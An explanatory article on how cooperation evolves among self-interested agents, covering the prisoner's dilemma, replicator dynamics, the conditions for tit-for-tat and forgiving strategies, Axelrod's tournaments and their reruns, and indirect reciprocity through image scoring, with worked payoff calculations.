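# How cooperative values evolve among agents: repeated play, reputation, mutual gain and equal power

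## The prisoner's dilemma and what it means for cooperation to evolve

Biologists, economists, anthropologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study the evolution of cooperation, or how agents that pursue their own advantage come to help one another. An agent is anything that acts and fares better or worse as a result, such as a bacterium, a person, a firm or a program. It cooperates when it accepts a loss so that another agent benefits. According to the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*, a lesson on the subject, every major transition in the history of life involved some new form of cooperation, such as the many-celled organism or the animal society. It is hard to explain how cooperation lasts, because an agent that accepts help and gives none gets the benefit without the loss, so it should do better than its generous neighbours and in time replace them. Biologists have struggled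 with this problem since Darwin, as Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) noted at the start of *The evolution of cooperation*.

### The game

Researchers usually state the difficulty as a game for two players, the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), the police have arrested two bank robbers and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor firearms offence. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

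Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses), so each has four possible payoffs. The table shows the payoffs for the player who chooses the row, using the numbers researchers most often use.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The dilemma comes from the order T > R > P > S. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A player can work this out without predicting the partner's choice or knowing the partner's payoffs.

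Most treatments of the repeated game also require that 2R exceed T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. This ensures that two players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns would give each player 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, compared with 3 a round from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do.

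A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

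Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game to test whether people actually reach this equilibrium. In January 1950, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they had two colleagues play a version with unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that constant defection by both would have earned the players nothing and 50 cents respectively, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium but also well short of full cooperation. This was only one pair of players, but Roth adds that experimenters have since seen the same pattern many times.

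Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the view that people play equilibrium strategies. Nash saw a draft and disagreed, and Flood printed his reply in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to the other player's earlier moves. He granted that constant defection was still its only exact equilibrium, but he thought the results would have been quite different if the experimenters had rotated the players and told nobody what the others were choosing. On his account, the two colleagues cooperated as much as they did because they kept playing each other and could respond to each other's moves.

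The mathematician Albert Tucker later invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts also credit him with the name, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name's earliest known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

A simpler form of the dilemma, the donation game, separates the cost of cooperation from its benefit. Each player decides whether to give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, where b is larger than c. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) takes this as its standard case. With b = 3 and c = 1, both players gain 2 if both give, and both get 0 if both refuse. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing saves a player exactly 1 whatever the partner does, so defection dominates here too. Ordinary barter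 can be a donation game. Suppose Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to hand theirs over. If each cap is worth three times as much to the other person as to its owner, they are playing the donation game. Because b exceeds c, the game is also positive-sum, meaning that some outcome leaves every party better off than no deal.

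### From two players to a population

Bacteria do not reason about payoffs, and nor, much of the time, do people. Evolutionary game theory drops the reasoning and asks which strategies become common when success breeds more of the same. Its founding concept comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price, who in 1973 put into circulation the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once common, cannot lose its place to a few players using another. Write π(X|Y) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy X against a player who uses Y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

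- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), so that newcomers do worse against the established players than those players do against one another; or
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ), so that newcomers do equally well against the established players but worse when they meet their own kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the clause about ties is needed, using a game in which every pairing gives each player 1, except that two players of strategy A get 2 each. A population that uses only strategy B is in equilibrium, because a lone A player gets the same 1 as everyone else. But nothing drives that player out, and once a second A player appears, the two can get 2 from each other and spread. Newcomers can therefore spread through a population in equilibrium even if they do no better than the residents at first.

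When players meet only once in the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. A rare cooperator can't invade a population of defectors, because it gets 0 from a defector, while defectors get 1 from each other. But a rare defector can invade a population of cooperators, because it gets 5 from a cooperator, while cooperators get only 3 from each other.

This definition leaves out how a population changes over time. Theorists most often model that change with the replicator dynamics, which Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call the first and most important dynamics in the field. A strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than the average payoff and shrinks when it earns less. In the version with discrete generations, a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied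 by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

In a large population where agents meet at random and half of them cooperate, a cooperator has an even chance of earning 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. A defector has an even chance of earning 5 or 1, an average of 3. The average across the whole population is 2.25, so the cooperators' share in the next generation is ½ × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third. The same formula gives the later rows of the table.

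| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.53 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.19 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Defectors out-earn cooperators in every generation, and everybody gets poorer as defectors spread, as the last column shows. Starting with more cooperators does not help. When 99 of every 100 agents cooperate, a defector still earns 4.96 and a cooperator 2.97. The speed of the decline depends on the assumption that agents live on this game alone. If each agent also had 10 units from elsewhere, cooperators would still decline, but more slowly, with their share falling from 50 to about 47 percent in the first step.

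The assumption that agents meet at random matters more. In a simulation in the Cultural Evolution Society's lesson, agents sit on a grid, play the donation game with their four neighbours and copy whichever neighbour scored highest. Cooperators who sit together benefit from one another's help. They spread if c is less than a quarter of b, and some clusters usually survive if c is less than half of b. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators would decline but usually survive. However, in runs where c was only a fifth of b, cooperation collapsed when agents had even a small chance, one in ten per step or less, of swapping places with strangers. People deal with many strangers, so fixed neighbourhoods can explain only a little of what they do.

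### What "evolve" covers

Strategies can spread without reproduction when agents copy one another, as they did on the grid. Suppose each person compares their latest payoff with that of someone chosen at random and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator dynamics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolutionary games. When children copy their parents, strategies pass down much as they would through genes. Selection can also occur within a single agent that learns by trial and error, since it repeats actions that worked and drops those that didn't. Engineers can evolve software by running many versions of a program against one another, discarding the low scorers and building the next versions from the rest.

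These processes differ in whether they can introduce a strategy that nobody already uses, and this affects cooperation. Genetic inheritance without mutation cannot, and neither can pure imitation. In the model, a population with only cooperators stays cooperative forever under either process, because there is no defector to copy. Agents that can work out what an untried strategy would earn discover defection by themselves.

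### Behaviour, strategy, norm and value

People who argue about whether cooperation evolves often mean different things by "cooperation". Suppose a merchant ships good cloth to a buyer in another town. The shipment is cooperative behaviour because it costs the merchant something and benefits the buyer. This behaviour follows from the merchant's strategy, a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of play, such as "ship good cloth unless the last payment failed to arrive".

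A norm is a rule that members of a group share for judging conduct. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) studies a norm under which an agent earns a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Each agent still needs its own strategy for acting on those judgements.

A cooperative value is a disposition to cooperate for its own sake, without calculating the advantage each time. A merchant who ships good cloth only because it is profitable will ship bad cloth in the week before he retires if he can get away with it, whereas one who holds the value will keep shipping good cloth. Until that week, nobody can tell the two apart by their shipments. Their payoffs are also identical until then, so selection, which works through payoffs, cannot favour either one. A model in which cooperation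 spreads is therefore evidence about behaviour, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about values.

Caring about a partner's payoff can make an agent cooperate, but it does not solve the evolutionary problem. In the donation game, where a gift takes 1 from the giver and adds 3 to the partner's payoff, an agent that gives its partner's payoff slightly more than a third of the weight it gives its own will give even to a stranger. It still loses 1 with every gift to a defector, so in a population that mixes at random it loses ground exactly as a plain cooperator does. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes an artificial agent that values others' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. For this agent, as for many people, it is hard to say whether the concern for others is a value or only a clever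 strategy.

### Four conditions and four disputes

Kinship is one way out of the dilemma, since helping relatives also promotes the genes they share with the helper. But people cooperate in networks much broader than their families, according to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*. For unrelated agents, researchers usually point to four conditions. First, the agents meet again and remember, so a defector can lose more in later rounds than it gains in this one, an idea that Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous. Second, they learn how others have treated third parties, so they can refuse a cheat they have never met. Third, they gain by working together, so each has a reason to seek partners and to be a partner others would choose. Fourth, none can dominate the rest, so each can get what the others have only if they offer it freely.

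Researchers disagree about whether repetition favours cooperation or only permits it, since two players who always defect are in equilibrium however often they meet. They also disagree about whether cooperation can survive when one agent is much stronger than its partners, and whether the four conditions produce values or only behaviour that lasts as long as it is useful. The AI researcher Beren Millidge took up a version of this last question, whether human values could survive among many competing AIs, in a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. Researchers disagree too about whether artificial agents, including those in which a large language model chooses the moves, respond to the four conditions as the theory predicts.

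## The case for repeated play: a long future and a memory of past moves

The biologist Robert Trivers made the classic case for repeated play in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). He imagined a drowning man who has an even chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty chance of dying with him. If the two will never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing by taking that risk. But if the rescuer later gets into the same trouble and the man he saved jumps in for him, each has faced a one-in-twenty risk twice, or about one in ten, instead of a one-in-two risk once. Both are better off, even if they are unrelated.

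The man who was saved could later refuse to save his rescuer. Trivers answered that selection will work against such a cheat if the rescuer then withholds all later help, and if that help would have benefited the cheat more than refusing did. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with a partner because of how that partner has treated you. Trivers noted that two individuals in this position are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

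He listed three circumstances that favour reciprocal altruism: individuals have many chances to help others over a lifetime, they keep meeting the same small set of others, and any two of them can give each other roughly equal benefits at roughly equal loss to themselves. Long lives, little movement between groups and a need for one another's help, for instance against predators, make these circumstances more likely.

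A strong dominance hierarchy makes reciprocal exchanges less likely, because a dominant animal can take what it wants and has no reason to give anything in return. Trivers gave the example that meat caught by one baboon tends to end up with the most dominant males, and he knew of no evidence that baboons share food. Dominant chimpanzees, by contrast, often leave a subordinate with its catch and beg for a piece. Trivers made an exception for fights, because even a dominant baboon can use an ally, so a weaker animal can offer help that the stronger one can't take by force.

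### How long the future must be

The repeated prisoner's dilemma lets us calculate how likely another meeting must be to sustain cooperation. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that two players meet for another round. If δ is the same after every round, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 1/2 and ten when δ is 0.9.

The harshest response to cheating is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. If two players both use this strategy, each gets R in every round. Counting each later round by the chance that it takes place, the total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every round after that, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

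R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). When δ is 1/2, the player can expect one later round on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. When δ is 0.9, the player can expect nine later rounds, so defecting gains 2 points and loses 18. The threat of permanent defection is also believable, because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium.

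In the donation game the same formula gives c/b. Nowak states this rule for direct reciprocity as the requirement that the chance of another meeting exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Bill and Rose, for whom b is three times c, can keep exchanging caps as long as the chance of another exchange is at least a third.

Permanent retaliation is a drastic policy, since a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it answers one defection with one defection. But this mildness gives a partner another way to cheat. A player can defect, cooperate through the punishment in the next round, and then defect again once tit-for-tat has returned to cooperation. Such a player gets T and S by turns. Over two rounds this brings T + δS, while steady cooperation brings R + δR, so cooperation is at least as good when

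δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the usual payoffs this threshold is 2/3, which corresponds to an average match of three rounds. Tit-for-tat must also withstand a partner who always defects, but that requires only the 1/2 already worked out, so 2/3 is enough for both. Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 that if neither constant defection nor alternation does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, no other strategy does.

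In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b. Each time a player defects against tit-for-tat, it saves c now and loses b in the next round, if there is one. The player therefore gains by defecting only when c is greater than δb, whatever pattern the defections follow.

Impatience makes cooperation harder to sustain, just as a short future does. If two players have a 70 percent chance of meeting again but value next round's payoff 5 percent less than the same payoff today, the effective δ is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. That is slightly too low to sustain tit-for-tat, although 0.7 would be high enough.

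### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

All of this assumes that the players never know which round is the last. Suppose two players know they will play exactly ten rounds. If both always cooperate, each gets 30 points. But a player who defects only in round ten gets 5 points instead of 3 and ends with 32, and the other player has no later round in which to punish the defection.

Both players can see this, so both expect defection in round ten whatever happens in round nine. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine. Against a partner who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, a player who does the same gets 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 points, and one who defects a round earlier gets 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. Since both players now expect defection in round nine too, round eight has no effect on what follows, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Both players therefore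 defect throughout and get 10 points each. This argument, called backward induction, is why Nash granted that constant defection was the only exact equilibrium of Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game.

Selection can produce the same result without any reasoning. In a population of tit-for-tat players who always play ten rounds, a newcomer that defects only in the last round earns 32 against residents who earn 30 from one another. Once these last-round defectors have taken over, they earn 28 from one another, and a newcomer that defects in the last two rounds earns 30 against them. Each takeover shortens cooperation by a round, as long as mutation keeps supplying strategies that defect a little earlier.

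Ending the game at random does not help sustain cooperation if the players know the maximum number of rounds. If they are certain that they will never play more than ten, they should still defect in round ten if they reach it, and the argument for defection works backward from there. The δ model avoids this problem because the future looks the same after every round, however many the players have completed. Real lives have a limit, so the model fits best where that limit is too distant or too vague for anyone to reason back from it.

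### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds show when tit-for-tat can persist once everybody uses it, but not how well it does among many other strategies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find that out by inviting people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

His first tournament drew 14 entries, mostly from academics who had studied the game. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Matches lasted 200 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of 504 points a match, where steady mutual cooperation would have earned 600. The strongest pattern in the results was that the eight programs that did not defect first, leaving aside the last few moves, took the top eight places. They averaged between 472 and 504 points,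 while the best of the rest averaged 401.

Everybody who entered the second tournament could study these results. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports 62 entrants plus the random program. The players no longer knew how long a match would last. Axelrod told them that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 moves. He then drew five match lengths at random and used them for every pair. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Only one of the top fifteen programs was ever the first to defect.

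According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to five properties. It was "nice", his word for never defecting first, and provocable, meaning that it answered a defection at once. It was also forgiving, free of envy and simple.

The scoring helps to explain why this combination worked. Two nice programs never defect against each other, so each earns 3 points a round, and more than half of the entries in the second tournament were nice. Quick retaliation limited what a program could gain by defecting to test its partner, and quick forgiveness meant that such a test did not always ruin the rest of the match. Tit-for-tat's simplicity also helped programs that tried to work out how it would respond, since the best strategy they could find against it was to cooperate.

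Freedom from envy needs more explanation, because tit-for-tat never outscored a partner. It defects only after its partner has defected, so a partner that defects collects the first 5 points, and tit-for-tat ends the match either level or 5 points behind. It won because Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, and it scored highly with many partners. If he had counted matches won, tit-for-tat would have won none, and a program that always defected could not have lost any. Total points are the better measure for evolution because a strategy's growth in the replicator dynamics depends on them.

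The right amount of forgiveness depended on who else was playing. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample, but nobody submitted it. Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it finished 24th. Some programs in that tournament tested a partner by defecting once and, if the partner did not retaliate, went on defecting every other round. They could easily exploit a program that ignored single defections.

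A strong score might also depend on having weak programs to exploit. To check this, Axelrod simulated a population in which each program's share grew or shrank each generation according to its score. His 1984 book, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, reports that the one program in the top fifteen that defected first did well for about 200 generations, then collapsed because the programs it exploited had disappeared. Tit-for-tat took the lead early and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations.

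Knight and colleagues have since tested how far these results depended on luck. They restored the surviving Fortran code from the second tournament and ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same match lengths, though they had to infer one of the five because Axelrod's report lists only four. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent, so different random numbers in 1980 could easily have produced another winner. Most programs finished within a few places of their original rank. The main exception at the top was Danny Champion's program, which dropped from second to twelfth, possibly because of a bug in the surviving code that the researchers corrected.

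Tit-for-tat's success depended more on its opponents than on luck. The original field was especially favourable to it, and it stayed hard to beat as long as the original programs made up most of the field. But an accompanying post, also called *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), reports that tit-for-tat did not win when the researchers entered every strategy in a modern software library, and that the best of the 1980 programs came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen were sophisticated strategies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

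No tournament can therefore show that tit-for-tat is the best way to play. Axelrod's account of good play is better supported, because in the reruns, as in 1980, the programs that did well tended to cooperate, to respond to defection and to forgive.

### How a few cooperators can spread among defectors

Players can return cooperation only after someone cooperates first. A lone tit-for-tat player does this, but it can't spread among players who always defect. In the first round it gets 0, while they get 1 from each other. After that it defects too and earns the same as they do, so it never makes up the lost point.

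Axelrod and Hamilton argued that a small group of reciprocators can spread among defectors if its members meet each other more often than they would by chance. The table shows each kind of player's expected payoff from a whole match when δ is 0.9.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Suppose a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points a round, or 30 each. Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 5 and then the same 9. Now suppose a small group of tit-for-tat players joins a large population of defectors, and each member plays a share p of its matches within the group. A member then averages 30p + 9(1 − p) points a match. The defectors average about 10, because they almost always meet one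 another and get 1 point a round. The tit-for-tat players do better than the defectors when p is more than 1/21, which is slightly less than one match in twenty.

The requirement is so small because the loss is small and fixed, while the gain grows with the length of the match. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector scores one point less than defectors score against each other, however long they play. When δ is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player who meets another scores 20 points more than defectors score against each other. The share has to exceed one in seven when δ is 2/3, the lowest value at which tit-for-tat is stable, but only one in 201 when δ is 0.99.

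Defectors cannot retake a population of tit-for-tat players by arriving in a group. Each defector scores 14 against a resident and 10 against a fellow defector, while the residents score 30 with one another. Clustering hurts the defectors, because they score even less against each other than against the residents. Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet.

Even if players meet at random instead of in clusters, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection, and so can spread, once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population. Starting from an even split, tit-for-tat grows from 50 to 62, 74, 84 and then 92 percent under the same replicator formula that reduced one-shot cooperators from 50 to 1 percent in four generations. These figures assume that only two strategies exist. When there are others, constant defection is one of many equilibria that repeated play allows.

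Axelrod and Hamilton suggested kinship as a source of the first clusters. Close relatives have a genetic reason to help each other even if they meet only once, and they often live near each other. If one of them starts to base its help on whether the other cooperates, the habit can later work between unrelated partners.

### What a player has to remember

Retaliation requires a player to recognise the partner and recall what that partner did. Tit-for-tat needs little more. Before every move, each program in Axelrod's second tournament received six pieces of information: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, both running scores and a random number. The tit-for-tat code that Knight and colleagues reprint uses only the opponent's last move, which it returns as its own.

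A player therefore needs to remember only one fact about each partner, but a player with many partners must also tell them apart. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that simple organisms can avoid having to do this. An animal that stays in one place and deals with a single partner can respond to whatever happened last without identifying anyone, and so can a bacterium that reacts to the chemistry of its surroundings. Territorial birds can similarly use location, treating the neighbour on a familiar boundary differently from a stranger.

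Axelrod found a human example in the trenches of the First World War, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs. The same units often faced each other across the same ground for weeks. In many quiet sectors they shot to miss or shelled at fixed times so that the enemy could take cover, and they retaliated if the other side did real damage. Soldiers did not have to recognise individual enemies, because they could retaliate against whoever held the opposite trench. According to Axelrod, the truces broke down when headquarters began to order raids. Commanders could confirm a raid from the prisoners or casualties, so the men could no longer fake aggression. The case shows that reciprocity does not require friendship. However, it is not an experiment, and other features of the war changed at the same time as the raids.

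Cooperation can survive quite unreliable memory if the future is long enough. Suppose both players use permanent retaliation, but a partner notices and remembers a defection only with probability q, and otherwise carries on as before. With the usual payoffs and δ at 0.9, defecting once gains 2 points and risks the 18 points that continued cooperation would have added in later rounds. Defecting brings no net gain when 18q is at least 2, so the partner needs to catch only one defection in nine. When δ is 1/2, only 2 later points are at risk, and the partner has to catch every defection.

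This works only when the cheat must keep dealing with the partner it cheated. A defector that finds a new tit-for-tat player for every round collects 5 points each time, because its victims never get the chance to retaliate, even if they remember what it did.

### When a player makes a mistake

The discussion so far has left out mistakes. People misread a message, miss a delivery date or press the wrong button, and a partner who sees only the result can't always tell a mistake from a betrayal. A single mistake does lasting damage to cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. In the table, C is cooperation, D is defection, and player A defects by accident in round 3. The last two columns show the same accident between two players of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy explained below.

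| Round | Tit-for-tat: A | Tit-for-tat: B | Win-stay, lose-shift: A | Win-stay, lose-shift: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | C |
| 4 | C | D | D | D |
| 5 | D | C | C | C |
| 6 | C | D | C | C |
| 7 | D | C | C | C |

In round 4, under tit-for-tat, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5 they switch roles, and they keep alternating until the match ends or one of them makes another mistake. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on, but if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to steady cooperation.

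Over a very long match, mistakes lead the pair to play all four combinations of moves equally often. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, the same as if both tossed coins. If mistakes are rarer, the pair only takes longer to reach this average. A long future makes retaliation effective, but it also gives mistakes more time to happen. If each player makes a mistake once in a hundred moves, most pairs finish a ten-round match without one. Hardly any would in a match of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament.

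Axelrod's first tournament had an example, although the defections were deliberate. A program called Joss played tit-for-tat but defected a tenth of the time when it would otherwise have cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this on the sixth move, and the two programs then took turns defecting. On the 25th move, Joss defected when it was its turn to cooperate, and both programs defected for the remaining 175 moves. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, while steady cooperation would have given each 600.

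Generous tit-for-tat repairs such quarrels by cooperating with some probability g after a defection. It always cooperates after the partner cooperates. If g is too high, players gain by defecting. A player who defects once gains T − R = 2 points in that round, then loses R − S = 3 points in the next if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. In a match with no foreseeable end, a single defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be as high as 1/3. A player who always defects would gain only if g were more than 1/2, so the limit on g is 1/3.

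When both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to three defections on average, including the mistake itself, and the chance of more than ten is under 2 percent. The limit on forgiveness falls as the future becomes less certain. It is 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26 percent when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 2/3. At 2/3, even ordinary tit-for-tat only just deters a cheat, so any forgiveness would make cheating worthwhile. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is higher, approaching two thirds as δ approaches 1, because the benefit a cheat stands to lose is larger relative to the cost it saves.

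Win-stay, lose-shift instead responds to the player's own payoff in the last round. The player repeats the move after one of the two higher payoffs, 5 or 3, and switches after 1 or 0. After A's accidental defection in the table, A has 5 points and defects again, while B has 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch, and cooperation returns two rounds after the mistake without a coin toss. The strategy also exploits a partner who always cooperates, since a player who defects by accident and gets 5 keeps defecting. Otherwise, players who never retaliate can multiply among cooperators in an evolving population and leave it open to defectors.

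Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a partner who always defects. It switches after every bad result, so it cooperates in every other round, and the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1. It can keep defectors out only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P). With the usual payoffs this threshold is 1, but δ is always below 1 in a match with an uncertain end. When δ is 0.9, a constant defector gets about 31 points against win-stay, lose-shift, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get 30 each. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, which is attainable but higher than the 1/3 that tit-for-tat needs.

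The best strategy therefore depends on how much cooperation a population already has. In the computer simulations that Nowak summarises, tit-for-tat first spreads among defectors, generous tit-for-tat then replaces it, and win-stay, lose-shift is better at sustaining cooperation once it is established. The cluster calculation shows why tit-for-tat, the harsher strategy, has to come first. When δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors if just over one in 21 of their matches is with each other. Win-stay, lose-shift players would need more than one in five, because they keep offering cooperation to every defector they meet.

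## The case for reputation: being judged by strangers

Tit-for-tat cannot deter a cheat who finds a new partner for every round. Nearly every partner is new in a city, or in a market where most buyers and sellers deal only once. Other people could retaliate on the victims' behalf if they knew what the cheat had done. Game theorists use the term indirect reciprocity for cooperating with someone, or refusing to, because of how that person has treated others.

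Trivers suggested in 1971 that the return for a good deed might come from a third party. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity and developed the idea, notably in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He thought that it grows out of direct reciprocity when other people are watching. Two neighbours who trade favours also show onlookers what sort of partners they are. A favour to somebody who can never return it may then benefit the giver, because it makes onlookers more willing to help. Alexander also argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity.

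He did not say exactly how the returns reach the person who helped. In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson considered one possibility, a ring in which A helps B, B helps C, and so on until somebody helps A. They concluded that this could work only in small, closed and long-lasting rings. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, instead gave every player a score that others could see.

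### Image scoring

In each round of the model, two players meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up c so that the recipient gains b. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one, while the recipient's score stays the same. Everyone starts at zero. Each player's strategy is a threshold, the lowest score a recipient can have and still get help from that player. A player with threshold 0 helps anyone whose score is zero or higher, a player with a very low threshold helps everybody, and a player with a very high one helps nobody.

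Nowak and Sigmund simulated 125 meetings per generation among 100 players, with the cost of helping set at one tenth of the benefit. Each player had two or three meetings in a lifetime and almost no chance of meeting the same partner again, so direct reciprocity could not work. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations of one run, every player had threshold 0.

Cooperation did not last forever when mutation kept introducing new strategies. When everyone has a good score, players who discriminate and players who help everybody behave the same way and earn the same, so those who help everybody can become common by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, until discriminators return and the cycle starts again. In a simpler version with a fixed number of rounds, defectors did better if they appeared rarely. A failed invasion removes many of the indiscriminate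 helpers and leaves more discriminators, so frequent invasions keep discriminators common enough to resist defectors.

### How much strangers must know

A version with only two scores shows how much information this kind of cooperation needs. A player's score is good if they helped the last time they were a donor and bad if they refused. Discriminators help a recipient unless they know the recipient's score is bad. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score.

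Suppose everyone is a discriminator with a good score, and one player refuses to help. The refusal saves c, but the player now has a bad score until the next time they are a donor and help. Since a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, they will on average be a recipient once before they are next a donor. The donor they meet will know about the refusal with probability q and withhold b. Refusing therefore saves c and loses qb on average, so helping pays when

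qb > c, or, rearranged, q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile only if strangers know a player's record more than one time in three. If they know it half the time, a player who refuses to help saves 1 but loses 1.5 on average. If they know it a quarter of the time, the player loses only 0.75 and comes out ahead by refusing. The rule has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, except that the chance of being recognised replaces the chance of meeting again.

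This calculation assumes that the game has no foreseeable end. If there is only a probability w of another round, the player can expect to be a recipient w/(2 − w) times before next being a donor, so the condition becomes qbw/(2 − w) > c. In terms of the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), this is the requirement that Nowak and Sigmund derived:

average number of rounds > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the average number of rounds must exceed two if everyone's record is known, five if half of records are known, and 41 if 35 percent are known. Missing information therefore greatly increases the number of rounds needed, even well before q, the share of records known, falls to one third.

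There must also be enough discriminators to reward a good record. In a long game, their share of the population must exceed c/(qb), which is one third when everyone knows every score (q = 1) and two thirds when q is one half. Like a lone tit-for-tat player, a single discriminator among defectors gets nothing in return for helping.

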